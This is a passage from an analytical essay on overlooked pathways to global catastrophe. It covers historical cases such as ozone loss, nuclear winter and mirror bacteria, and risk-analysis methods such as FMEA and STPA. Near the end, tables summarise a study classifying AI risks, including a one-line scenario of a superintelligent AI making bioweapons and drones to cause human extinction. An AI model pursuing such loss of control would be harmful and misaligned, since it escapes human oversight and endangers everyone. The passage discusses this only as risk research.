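Kuhlemann (2019), in *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, made a more definite claim about which dangers people overlook. She called many of the risks commonly regarded as existential "sexy", and some other global catastrophic risks "unsexy". In a 2018 conference talk, *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, she argued that sexy risks get more resources and air time, while people neglect unsexy risks, play them down or redescribe them as something else. She attributed this to the complexity of unsexy risks, their slow onset and the way they play on cognitive biases. She thought unsexy risks might be far more urgent than some or even all of the sexy ones.

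*A gentle introduction to risk frameworks beyond forecasting*, by Nathaniel Cooke, summarises the contrast. Sexy risks are neat to reason about and centre on technology. Unsexy risks are gradual, come from how people behave, and are hard to study or explain. Prosaic pathways overlap with unsexy risks, but they can also be sudden and technical, like the faulty update in the earlier computing example, which was an ordinary mistake.

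Kuhlemann's main example of an unsexy risk is human overpopulation, which she considered the most pervasive global catastrophic risk. People could agree with her about the bias and still disagree about the example. Birth rates have fallen in most of the world, so someone might give overpopulation a low priority because they expect growth to end, rather than because they find the subject dull or awkward. Someone else might work on water shortages or soil loss without using the word "overpopulation", so counting the researchers who use a particular label is a poor way to measure neglect.

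Her contrast suggests where to look for neglected pathways, but it can't show that those pathways are dangerous. Many slow and boring problems will never threaten civilisation. A risk may also attract attention because it is both exciting and large.

### Studying hazards one at a time

A list can include every major hazard and still miss pathways that involve several of them. Cremer and Kemp argue that existential-risk research too often takes a single hazard, such as climate change, and asks whether it could kill everyone. They consider "Is this an existential risk?" a naive question. They would rather ask how much a process or event raises the overall likelihood of extinction, and through what plausible pathways, given the state of the world it happens in.

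They point to climate science and disaster research, where researchers assess hazards together with exposure, vulnerability and response. In the earlier outage, the faulty update was the hazard. Exposure was the number of organisations that used the computing service, vulnerability was their inability to work without it, and response was what engineers and governments did next. Someone who studied only faulty updates would have missed most of the reasons the outage became a disaster.

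Volcanoes are another example. Cremer and Kemp note that Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* focuses on supervolcanoes as a possible existential catastrophe. But a smaller eruption could have catastrophic effects if it damaged infrastructure that many other systems depend on. An analyst who ranked eruptions only by size would miss that pathway.

Slovic and colleagues found similar omissions in technical risk assessments, including failures to consider how parts of a system affect one another. The designers of the DC-10 airliner had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together.

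Sometimes it helps to start from a weak point instead of a hazard. New Zealand produces a great deal of food but relies on roads to move it, and it has closed its only oil refinery. A war, a pandemic or a distant volcanic eruption could each interrupt fuel imports and disrupt food deliveries in similar ways. Someone who wrote a separate chapter on each disaster might overlook the refinery because it isn't specific to any one of them.

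Cremer and Kemp also object to how researchers choose among hazards. They argue that the field often prioritizes AI over climate change partly because there is less evidence to limit what people can imagine AI doing, so researchers can tell what seems like a more complete story of extinction that nobody can yet rule out. In their view, a field that looks for one hazard capable of killing everyone "will end up writing science fiction", and its choice of hazards will reflect researchers' preferences, biases and imagination.

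This criticism is partly persuasive, because a complete story can seem more likely than it is. But a shortage of data does not make a danger small. If there is good evidence that one hazard can do only limited harm, and little such evidence for another, it can be reasonable to worry more about the second. Cremer and Kemp's approach also requires speculation, because nobody has observed how several failing systems would together cause human extinction.

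There are also good reasons to study hazards separately. A simple model of one hazard gives a clear result that other people can check. A model in which everything affects everything else may be more realistic, but it may be too complicated to use or to help anyone decide what to do first. Some interactions also reduce risk, as when a pandemic prompts hospitals to keep more supplies in stock. It makes sense to start with a simple model and add connections when they could change the answer, though someone has to look for them.

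### Justified priority or oversight

The best reply to these criticisms is that a few dramatic hazards may account for most of the risk. Suppose three hazards have a combined probability of 9%, and thirty less familiar ones have a combined probability of 1%. Reducing the first probability by 6% of its present level would remove 0.54 percentage points of risk, which is more than the 0.5 points removed by halving the second. Unless the less familiar risks were much easier to reduce, researchers would be right to spend most of their time on the three hazards.

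It is hard to know that the three hazards carry 9 of the 10 points. Students who saw the first short diagram of the car attributed 86% of starting failures to the battery, the fuel system and the engine. Students who saw the full diagram attributed 53% to the same three. The first group would have sincerely said that it was concentrating on the most important causes.

Researchers do sometimes allow for what they have missed. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six and the risk from unforeseen dangers of human origin at one in thirty, a substantial allowance equal to a fifth of the total. The car experiment gives some reason to suspect that such allowances are too small, but it can't show how large this one should be.

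Researchers could test how much their estimates depend on the list by repeating the car experiment on themselves. One group of experts would divide the total risk among the entries on a long list of hazards, and another would do the same with several entries removed. If the second group put less in the catch-all than the first group put in the catch-all and the removed entries combined, its estimates for the remaining hazards would depend partly on what was listed. Nobody would need to know the true probabilities, but the test could only show how experts treat pathways the organisers had already thought of.

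Past decisions are also useful evidence. A pathway's low priority may be justified if researchers examined it, gave a reason for thinking it small, and said what would change their minds. If nobody ever wrote the pathway down, researchers have not judged it. Their reason for giving a pathway low priority has to be specific, because experts' confidence alone is weak evidence. In a test that Slovic and colleagues describe, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of the seven ranges did.

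Incident records could test the earlier links in a pathway. Analysts would fix their categories in advance and predict what share of incidents would fall outside them. If they expected 10% and found 40%, they would have good reason to think the list was incomplete. The test works less well for the later links, since the most common small accidents may have different causes from the worst disasters.

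It would also help to study some randomly chosen neglected pathways, each for a fixed time, and compare the results with what an equally short study of a well-known hazard would have found. The studies need to be equally short because years of work can make almost any danger look more detailed and credible. The present priorities would look much better justified if nearly all the neglected pathways turned out to have a strong barrier that nobody could easily remove. If several instead looked about as dangerous as the well-known hazards had at the same stage, researchers probably overlooked them for reasons unrelated to their danger.

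## Pathways that were recognised late

Five once-neglected pathways have since been studied thoroughly, though they are not a random sample. In four of them, scientists had overlooked a causal link, and finding it changed how dangerous the hazard seemed. In the fifth, physicists thought of a way people might accidentally destroy the world, then calculated that it would not happen. None of the five has led to an existential catastrophe, and some probably never could, but each has a record of what people already feared, what they had missed and how someone noticed.

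### Chlorine and the ozone layer

Ozone in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Around 1970, scientists who worried about it were mainly worried about aircraft. The Dutch scientist Paul Crutzen had shown that nitrogen oxides control the amount of ozone in the middle stratosphere, through two reactions that Müller, Pöschl and colleagues (2023), in *Paul J. Crutzen*, set out:

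NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

Nitric oxide (NO) destroys an ozone molecule in one reaction, and a second reaction regenerates the NO, which can then destroy another. A little pollution can therefore remove a lot of ozone. Supersonic planes would release nitrogen oxides at the height of the ozone layer, and these emissions were the first threat to the layer that anyone studied.

Crutzen found the mechanism by questioning a calculation that gave about the right amount of ozone. In *Paul J. Crutzen*, an interview on the Nobel Prize website, he recalled that the accepted reactions gave this result only because the reaction rates were wrong, so something else had to be destroying ozone. According to *The environment as seen through the life of a journal*, he had been an engineer specialising in bridges until a meteorology department in Stockholm hired him in 1959 to help with computer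 programming.

The remaining link was chlorine. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, insulation and spray cans, and the gases seemed safe because they hardly react with anything. The chemist Sherwood Rowland, who had mostly worked on radioactive atoms, learned that James Lovelock had detected a CFC in air far from any factory and wondered where it would end up. In 1974 he and Mario Molina concluded that CFCs are so stable that nothing removes them in the lower atmosphere. They drift up until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone in a cycle much like Crutzen's.

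Calculations in 1974 had shown that chlorofluorocarbons, which had seemed harmless, could threaten the whole planet, but they did not show where the damage would be worst or include all the chemistry behind it. In 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues reported measurements showing that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. The 1974 chemistry did not explain this ozone hole. As Müller and colleagues recount, researchers found over the next two years that reactions on particles in the cold polar stratosphere were essential to its formation, along with another ozone-destroying cycle specific to those conditions.

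Governments agreed to phase out CFCs under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, an effort that Scientific American calls largely successful. Ozone loss alone probably would not have ended civilisation, but it would have harmed people and crops almost everywhere. It was a latent risk in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' sense, since millions of people contributed to it by buying everyday products such as fridges and deodorant without knowing the harm.

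### Smoke and nuclear winter

Crutzen's ozone research led him, more or less by accident, to his other major discovery. In 1980 Jeannie Peterson, the editor of the environmental journal Ambio, commissioned studies of the long-term effects of a war using half of the American and Soviet nuclear weapons (KAUST, *Professor Georgiy Stenchikov receives the Future of Life Award*, 2022). Crutzen, who had joined the journal's editorial board in 1972, studied the atmospheric effects with the chemist John Birks. He originally planned to study ozone again, because nuclear explosions also produce nitrogen oxides.

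Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter* lists blast, fire, fallout and possibly ozone loss as the major effects that people already feared. They feared fire because it would kill people nearby, but hardly anyone had considered what its smoke would do to people on other continents.

Crutzen had studied the burning of forests and other vegetation before he and Birks pointed out in 1982 that a nuclear war could ignite huge forest fires, whose dark smoke would block sunlight. They did not say whether the surface would become colder or warmer, according to *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far* (Robock, Xia and colleagues, 2023). In 1983 Richard Turco and colleagues realised that burning cities and industrial areas would produce even more smoke than forests, that soot would rise into the stratosphere, and that the resulting cooling, which they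 called nuclear winter, could be severe.

The height of the smoke matters because rain washes particles out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but they can stay in the stratosphere for years. Sunlight also heats the soot, which makes it rise further.

Turco's group already had most of the tools it needed. *The Discovery of Global Warming* recounts that Turco and others had built a computer model of a haze-filled atmosphere to study the extinction of the dinosaurs. James Pollack and Brian Toon had been working with the astronomer Carl Sagan on how volcanic haze affects the climate. A war would fill the air with a different kind of particle, but the calculation was similar.

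The basic facts behind nuclear winter had been available for years. In 1950, smoke from a forest fire in western Canada crossed the continent and made Washington several degrees cooler than forecast. A later Physics Today article mentions this case and adds that some studies in the mid-1960s had loosely suggested that smoke from a nuclear war might affect the climate, but that nobody worked out the size of the effect until Crutzen and Birks. Dust from such a war might cool the northern hemisphere by about 1°C, whereas the first nuclear-winter calculations, which included soot, gave a maximum drop of about 35°C.

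Countries outside the war now had almost as much reason to fear it as those fighting, because their crops could fail too. In the Soviet Union, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov reached a similar result with the first three-dimensional climate model of the problem, which had only two atmospheric layers. Later studies softened the most extreme predictions. Turco and colleagues reported in their 1990 review, *Climate and Smoke*, that several international assessments had reaffirmed the basic physics.

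Robock and colleagues argue that fear of nuclear winter helped end the arms race. In a 1985 interview, Ronald Reagan compared nuclear winter to the volcanic eruption that caused a year without a summer, and Mikhail Gorbachev later called the research "a great stimulus to us". These remarks are good evidence that both leaders had heard of the theory, but weaker evidence that it changed what they did, since they had other reasons to reduce their arsenals and two members of Robock's team had helped develop the theory.

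### The argument about soot

How cold it would get depends above all on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. One can write this as a product:

soot aloft = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per unit of fuel burned × share of the soot that rises high enough.

If each of the five factors is half as large as assumed, the amount of soot is 1/32 of the estimate. Modest disagreements about each factor can therefore lead one person to predict a global famine and another to predict a few cool summers.

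Such disagreements had begun by 1985, when Small and Bush recalculated the fuel available at rural targets and found 10 to 100 times less than earlier estimates, according to a National Academies review from the 1980s. The review describes their method as more thorough than previous ones, but they applied it only to rural areas, and cities were expected to supply much of the smoke.

Research revived around 2007 with much better climate models. Robock's team simulated the effects of 150 million tonnes of soot, an amount they thought American and Russian weapons could still produce. They found that summer temperatures would fall below freezing over much of the northern hemisphere and that the effects would last more than a decade. They also estimated that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs would produce 5 million tonnes of soot and cool the world by more than 1°C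 on average. *Extinction of the human species* cites a later estimate that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between America and Russia. It also cites Reisner and colleagues, who predicted that less soot would form and spread, with less severe results.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds that scientists' views largely divide by employer. Those at universities and civilian laboratories have mostly predicted severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have mostly doubted it. In the 1980s Edward Teller, a leading weapons physicist, argued that the uncertainties were too great to know whether the climate would cool, rather than directly denying that it might. Ross suspects that institutional interests have shaped these judgments, and he criticises the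 weapons laboratories for not collaborating with civilian researchers. He may be right about the interests, but they exist on both sides and don't settle physical questions such as how high smoke would rise from a burning city. Robock and colleagues, for example, openly campaign to abolish nuclear weapons.

Evidence from wildfires confirms that the link is physically possible. *Constraints on the modeled vertical distribution of smoke* notes that the storm clouds above intense fires can carry smoke into the lower stratosphere, where it can affect the climate about as much as a moderate volcanic eruption. But a modern city contains different fuel from a forest, and a nuclear blast would turn part of the city into rubble, which may burn differently.

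The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a new assessment that the US Congress called for in 2021, set out the whole causal pathway from the choice of targets to the effects on society. The committee did no modelling itself but described four scenarios for other researchers to model, with 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands, more than the world now has. The committee called the removal of soot by rain and similar processes a major unknown.

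The National Academies judged that knowledge of how the climate behaves is relatively robust, but that much less is known about how cities burn and how people fight wars and respond to shortages. Their committee recommended running different models on the same scenarios to see where the results diverge. According to Ross, existing studies largely agree that a large amount of high-altitude soot would cool the planet substantially, but disagree on whether that much soot would reach that altitude. As of 2026, credible estimates for a large war range from limited cooling to a famine that kills billions. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

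### Moderate eruptions in the wrong place

Volcanic eruptions can also put haze into the stratosphere, and for a long time this was the main reason to consider them a global danger. The volcanic explosivity index (VEI) rates eruptions from 0 to 8, and each step in the upper part of the scale means roughly ten times as much erupted material. The 1815 eruption of Tambora, a VEI 7, cooled much of the world and ruined harvests in Europe. According to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, another eruption of magnitude 7 would probably be a global catastrophe, and one of magnitude 8 or more could in the worst case end civilisation or humanity. If eruptions do their worst damage through the climate, it makes sense to study the biggest ones.

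Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021) argued in *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions* that researchers had neglected how eruptions could lead to global catastrophe by disrupting infrastructure, a pathway Cremer and Kemp also point to. In 2010, ash from a VEI 4 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland closed European airspace and cost the world economy about $5 billion. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines was about 100 times larger but cost only about $740 million in 2021 dollars. Eyjafjallajökull's eruption cost more because it happened upwind of some of the world's busiest airports.

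Mani, Tzachor and Cole compared the locations of volcanoes capable of VEI 3 to VEI 6 eruptions with those of shipping lanes, flight routes, undersea cables and important factories, and identified seven "pinch points" where the two overlap. One is northern Taiwan, where ash could close the port and cut the power that chip factories depend on. Another is the Luzon Strait between Taiwan and the Philippines, through which at least 17 cables run. Part of that pathway had already occurred in 2006, when an earthquake triggered underwater landslides that cut nine cables, which 11 ships took 49 days to repair.

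The new link made moderate eruptions look more dangerous, but it is hard to say how much more. In their short commentary, Mani and colleagues do not estimate how likely any of the cascades is. The largest loss they cite is up to $7.63 trillion over five years, from a model of a VEI 6 eruption at Mount Rainier in the United States. That is roughly 1.5% of world output over the same period, at about $100 trillion a year. Such a loss would be painful but not a collapse, and a pathway to existential catastrophe would need several more links, such as a war or pandemic during the disruption.

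Their argument is more useful for choosing a remedy, because nobody knows how to stop a super-eruption, but companies can lay cables along different routes and build factories in different places. Researchers have since examined individual links more closely, as in the 2025 paper *Volcanic eruptions and the global subsea telecommunications network*. The older view persists in *No Place to Hide?*, which treats the direct effects of eruptions, such as falling ash, as a global danger mainly at VEI 7 and 8.

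### A goal that became a warning

Some of the people who recognised the danger of mirror bacteria had hoped to create them. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life uses the same form of each of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form throughout. Nobody has made one, and ordinary bacteria could not gradually evolve into mirror bacteria.

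For years, creating mirror cells was mainly a scientific ambition. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that as recently as 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a project to create synthetic mirror cells and "safely deploy" them. A few scientists had written about possible dangers, but nobody had analysed them thoroughly.

The danger of mirror cells was recognised late because the relevant knowledge was split between fields. *Mirror cell life dangers* (2025), a news article, describes how the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala changed her mind while talking to scientists from other fields in 2023 and 2024. Synthetic biologists knew that such cells might become possible, but Adamala had assumed that the immune system would find a way to detect any invader, and had not known how much it relies on the handedness of molecules. Experts in immunology, ecology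 and biosafety knew why mirror cells might be dangerous, but had thought of them as science fiction, so neither group had reason to worry until they talked to each other.

The conversations grew into a working group of 38 scientists, most of whom had been sceptical at first. In December 2024 they warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) that mirror bacteria would probably evade many of the defences of people, animals and plants, and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species.

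They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also wanted funders to refuse to support such work, but they proposed no new restrictions on most research into individual mirror molecules, some of which may be useful as medicines. A published warning can itself be hazardous information, but the technology was at least a decade away, so there was time to agree on rules before anyone could misuse it. Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat*, by two members of the group, later gave a range of 10 to 30 years.

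*Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024) lists events planned for 2025 in France, Britain and Singapore to examine the findings and discuss prevention. The Biologist reports that researchers have scaled back or abandoned the projects to build mirror cells. This is a quick change, since the field was receiving public money to build such cells five years before the warning.

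The evidence is still indirect, coming from experiments on separate molecules and from knowledge of ordinary infections. Nobody could test the complete pathway without creating the hazard that the group wants to avoid. The group's broad expertise makes an elementary mistake less likely, but scientists who remained unconvinced had little reason to sign. Adamala and colleagues invited others to look for flaws, and the most useful replies would identify a specific barrier that the group underestimated.

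### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

By contrast, physicists considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere before anyone had built a nuclear bomb. In 1941 Enrico Fermi suggested to Edward Teller that a fission explosion, which splits heavy atoms, could start fusion in deuterium, a form of hydrogen. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) describes a meeting in Berkeley in July 1942 at which Teller, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others discussed fusion. Teller raised the fear that if a bomb could ignite deuterium, it might also ignite the nitrogen in the air. Bethe soon calculated that this fear was unfounded.

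Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a 1946 report, a year after the first nuclear explosions. A fire spreads only if it produces energy faster than it loses it. They therefore calculated a safety factor,

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained,

for air heated to various temperatures. A value above 1 means that the reaction dies out. Even with deliberately pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen nuclei react, losses always exceeded gains. The factor fell to about 1.6 at temperatures far beyond what the bombs of the time could produce throughout a large enough volume of air, and another form of energy loss would then have provided extra protection.

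The report still recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. This was wise, because bomb designers could miss a reaction. In 1954 the Castle Bravo test released about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, largely because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute little. That mistake did not affect the conclusion about nitrogen, but it is an example of the argument failure that worried Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg. More than 2,000 nuclear tests have now taken place without igniting the atmosphere, but that evidence was not available before the first one.

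The calculation ruled out the pathway because a single barrier was enough to block it, and that barrier was a law of physics that holds everywhere. Few other pathways are so simple. The physics of sunlight and soot is also well understood, but we can't use it to predict how many cities a general will decide to bomb.

### How people found the missing links

| Case | Who made the connection | Question that led to it | Role of measurement |
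|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss from CFCs | Chemists new to the ozone layer | Where does a stable gas end up? | Detected CFCs before the theory, and the ozone hole after it |
| Nuclear winter | Experts on air chemistry, dinosaur extinction and volcanic haze | What would a war do to the environment? | Forest fires gave early hints and now help to test the theory |
| Moderate eruptions | Researchers on existential risk, sustainability and geography | What depends on the places an eruption could hit? | The cost of the 2010 eruption showed that size was a poor guide |
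| Mirror bacteria | Synthetic biologists, immunologists, ecologists and others | What would happen if such a cell escaped? | Experiments on separate molecules |
| Ignition of the air | The bomb's own designers | What else might the explosion ignite? | Very little at first |

Specialists from another field were important in the first four cases. They seldom had to discover a new law of nature, because what one group had overlooked was often common knowledge in another. But outsiders aren't always necessary. The bomb designers themselves looked for the worst possible side effect of their project and took it seriously enough to do the calculation.

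All five discoveries involved a question about indirect effects, but asking it was not always enough. People mentioned smoke, the missing link, in the 1960s, but little changed until somebody estimated its size. An estimate can also make a danger look smaller, as it did for fuel at rural targets and for the ignition of the air, so a newly noticed pathway does not always justify more alarm.

In the volcanic case, by contrast, earlier volcanologists could not have identified the pathway, because people had not yet built undersea internet cables or advanced chip factories near volcanoes. A hazard assessment that was complete fifty years ago can therefore become incomplete without anyone having made a mistake, and experts may need to examine the hazard again.

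Drawing firmer lessons from these cases would be risky, because they include only pathways that somebody eventually noticed. Suppose there are 100 neglected pathways. Twenty span two sciences, and researchers notice half of them. The other 80 are ordinary failures inside institutions, and researchers notice only 5% of them. A historian would then find 14 late discoveries, of which 10, or 71%, came from connecting two sciences. But 76 of the 86 pathways still unnoticed, or 88%, would be inside institutions, so someone who searched only where past discoveries had come from would miss most of them.

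The five cases may be skewed in this way. They all involve physics, chemistry, biology or geology, where a few experts can often make a rough estimate or run an experiment. Nobody can as easily calculate how a hospital will function after ten years of relying on software. The record also leaves out most of the occasions when people from different fields met, asked about indirect effects and found nothing, so we can't use it to estimate how often such conversations succeed.

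## Methods for finding neglected pathways

Synthetic biologists and immunologists recognised the danger of mirror bacteria partly because they happened to talk to each other. A deliberate search makes such discoveries depend less on luck. Researchers can start from the systems people need to survive, the parts of a machine, the instructions that people and machines give each other, or what specialists in different fields have noticed. The choice of starting point greatly affects which pathways they miss.

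### Starting from what has to fail

Most research on global catastrophes begins with an event, such as an eruption, and follows it forward. Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2024), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, a reprint of a 2018 paper, instead divided a catastrophe into three things that have to go wrong:

- A critical system breaks down. This can be any system, from the climate to the food supply, whose disturbance could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its present form.
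- The failure spreads around the world, through air and water, through human networks such as air travel, or through things that copy themselves, such as viruses, computer worms and ideas.
- People fail to prevent or limit the damage, because of mistakes by individuals, groups, institutions or the international system.

The analyst first needs lists of systems, spread mechanisms and human failures, ideally from experts on each, and then draws a grid with the systems on one side and the spread mechanisms on the other, marking where known scenarios fall. Avin and colleagues did this for eight scenarios, including asteroid impact, nuclear war, a natural pandemic and weaponised AI.

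Researchers can use the grid to find both overlaps and gaps. Asteroids, super-eruptions and nuclear war could all block sunlight and ruin harvests, so a way of producing food without sunlight would help against all of them. Researchers can also investigate combinations that have no known scenario. For example, they might combine the food system with the spread of ideas, and ask what would happen if farmers everywhere recommended the same planting software to each other and it gave them all the same bad advice.

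Human failures are harder to fit into the grid, because a pandemic that begins with neglected veterinary checks falls in the same squares as one that begins with a laboratory leak. Avin and colleagues left a table that includes human failures for later work. With, say, 45 critical systems, ten spread mechanisms and ten kinds of human failure, it would have 4,500 combinations. Avin and colleagues also acknowledged that even an exhaustive search would not rule out surprises. If a critical system is missing from the list, the table will omit every combination that includes it.

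Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, also a reprint from 2018, added vulnerability and exposure, the ideas that Cremer and Kemp later took from disaster research. They wrote

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

None of these quantities has a unit, so the formula is only a reminder that a modest hazard can be dangerous to a society that is fragile enough. A few hazards, such as a physics experiment that destroyed the Earth, would be so overwhelming that vulnerability hardly mattered. For the rest, Liu and colleagues classified weaknesses by how they arise:

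| Origin | Meaning | Example of a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | It comes with being human | People need food, water and air almost constantly |
| Passive | Nobody has built a defence | Governments invest too little in food sources for a volcanic winter |
| Active | Something people built or do creates it | Farms around the world grow the same few staple crops |
| Intentional | Someone keeps it on purpose | Intelligence agencies leave flaws in software so that they can exploit them |

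An analyst using this method picks a weakness and asks which hazards, including minor ones, could reach it. This produces a list of weak points and some idea of who could repair them. The intentional category is especially useful because it leads the analyst to ask who benefits from the weakness. For instance, keeping nuclear forces ready to launch as soon as they detect an attack raises the risk of accidental war, but military planners accept that risk for the sake of deterrence. An engineer who assumed everyone wanted to remove the danger would misunderstand why it persists.

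The method's limitation is that almost everything is vulnerable to something, and the categories don't help to rank the results. The categories can also overlap. For example, Liu and colleagues list supervolcanoes as an ontological exposure and the lack of a warning system for them as a passive vulnerability. They also warn that attempts to remove a weakness may create new risks.

### Failures of parts and failures without a broken part

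Engineers have a more detailed method, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). It needs a list of a system's parts or of the steps in a process. For each one, a team asks how it could fail, what would cause the failure, what would happen next and how anyone would notice. The team then usually scores the failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for frequency and for how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the scores. Here is part of such a table for the computing service in the earlier example, with invented scores:

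| Part | Possible failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update system | Sends a wrong setting everywhere | Every customer loses the service | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |
| Engineers' login | Stops when the service stops | Nobody can undo the update | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
| Hospital generator | Runs out of fuel | Wards lose power | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 |

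The login comes first because nobody would notice the problem until they needed to log in during an outage. A discussion of cyberwar or superintelligence would easily miss such an ordinary link. The ranking itself deserves less trust because the scores show only an order. Scores of 9, 2 and 3 give the same product as 3, 6 and 3, although the first failure might kill thousands of people and the second might be a nuisance. FMEA also usually considers one failure at a time, so a long power cut that disables several barriers can appear as several unrelated rows.

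It can also miss accidents in which every part works. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999. The jolt of the legs unfolding produced a brief signal, which was normal. The software treated the signal as a touchdown, as its programmers had specified, and shut off the engines while the lander was still about 40 metres above the ground.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, looks for such interactions. It needs a description of who or what controls each part of the system, and has four steps:

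1. Decide which losses to prevent and which conditions could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of the instructions that controllers give and the information they get back.
3. For each instruction, ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it in the wrong situation, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out how each dangerous case could come about.

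Suppose the grid operator asks large customers to use less electricity on a cold evening. A computing company complies by pausing service to its lowest-paying customers, one of which schedules fuel deliveries to power stations. The stations run short of fuel, so the grid operator asks for deeper cuts and the company pauses more customers, even though no equipment has failed and everyone has followed their instructions.

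FMEA would probably miss this sequence, and the loop would be hard to represent in a basic fault tree. STPA could find the sequence at the third step, because a request to use less electricity is dangerous when the company responds by pausing fuel deliveries. At the fourth step, the team would learn that the grid operator doesn't know which customers' deliveries the company pauses, and that the company doesn't know which of those customers the grid depends on. An agreed list of protected customers would be a fairly inexpensive solution.

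STPA produces a set of scenarios and safety requirements, without probabilities, and the set can easily be longer than anyone has time to read. The method also depends on the diagram. A company can draw one for its own operations, but nobody controls world trade, and analysts might disagree about which governments, firms and markets to include.

### Asking people what they have noticed

In horizon scanning, organisers typically invite specialists from many fields to submit a few recent, little-known developments that might become important. The participants privately score the combined list for novelty, plausibility and possible effect. They discuss the leading entries and then score them again, still privately, so that prominent participants have less influence on the others' scores. This produces a short list of developments to watch. Avin and colleagues suggested combining horizon scanning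 with their grid, using the grid to generate scenarios and the scan to look for early signs of them.

Averaging the scores can eliminate the entries the organisers were hoping for. If an immunologist scores a warning 9 out of 10 and nine colleagues from other fields score it 2, the average is 2.7. A familiar worry that everyone scores 4 will rank higher. The organisers could keep any entry with a single very high score until the person who gave it has explained why.

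The emphasis on novelty also makes prosaic pathways easier to overlook. A hospital that replaces a few experienced staff with software each year may never do anything newsworthy. Organisers can partly correct for this by inviting people who run hospitals, ports and power grids, and by asking what has gradually become harder to do without.

### Six AI risks described along seven dimensions

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, used combinations to describe dangers from AI. The study covers six commonly discussed risks. Companies' tests of their models typically cover three of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. Chin added gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict because they have different characteristics and people increasingly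 see them as credible. The seven dimensions are:

- intent, or whether someone means to cause the harm
- competency, or whether AI succeeds at something people don't want or fails at something they do want
- entity, or whether humans, AI systems or a combination cause it
- polarity, or whether it comes from a single agent or from several interacting
- linearity, or whether it follows a simple chain or involves feedback and cascades
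- reach, or whether it stays mostly with those involved (internal) or spills over to others (external)
- order, or whether it is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one, as when mass unemployment leads to political breakdown

| Risk | Intent | Competency | Entity | Polarity | Linearity | Reach | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Intentional | Competent | Humans | Single | Linear | Internal | First |
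| Cyberattack | Intentional | Competent | Variable | Single | Linear | Internal | First |
| Sudden loss of control | Variable | Competent | AI | Single | Linear | Internal | First |
| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Competent | Variable | Multiple | Non-linear | Internal | First |
| Environmental damage | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Linear | External | First |
| Geopolitical conflict | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Non-linear | External | Second |

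The dimensions are meant to help find remedies that work for many risks at once. For example, checking customers' identities can help against any kind of intentional misuse, and Chin recommends STPA for non-linear risks. Some classifications are debatable. An engineered pathogen would mostly kill people who had nothing to do with making or using it, so "internal" seems an odd description of its reach.

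Chin also modelled a pathway for each risk, with a hazard, an event that releases it and a consequence, and gave a historical comparison:

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | A model with CBRN capabilities | Someone releases an agent | Mass injury and death | The 2001 anthrax letters in the United States |
| Cyberattack | A model that can attack computers | Someone carries out an attack | Damaged infrastructure, disrupted supplies, more conflict | Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges |
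| Sudden loss of control | A superintelligent AI | The AI makes bioweapons and drones | Human extinction | The 1973 coup in Chile |
| Gradual loss of control | AI systems with general abilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose autonomy | The 2010 Flash Crash in American share prices |
| Environmental damage | Energy-hungry data centres | Use of high-carbon energy grows | Environmental harm | CFCs and the ozone layer |
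| Geopolitical conflict | Unstable relations between states | Almost any trigger | War | The Cold War |

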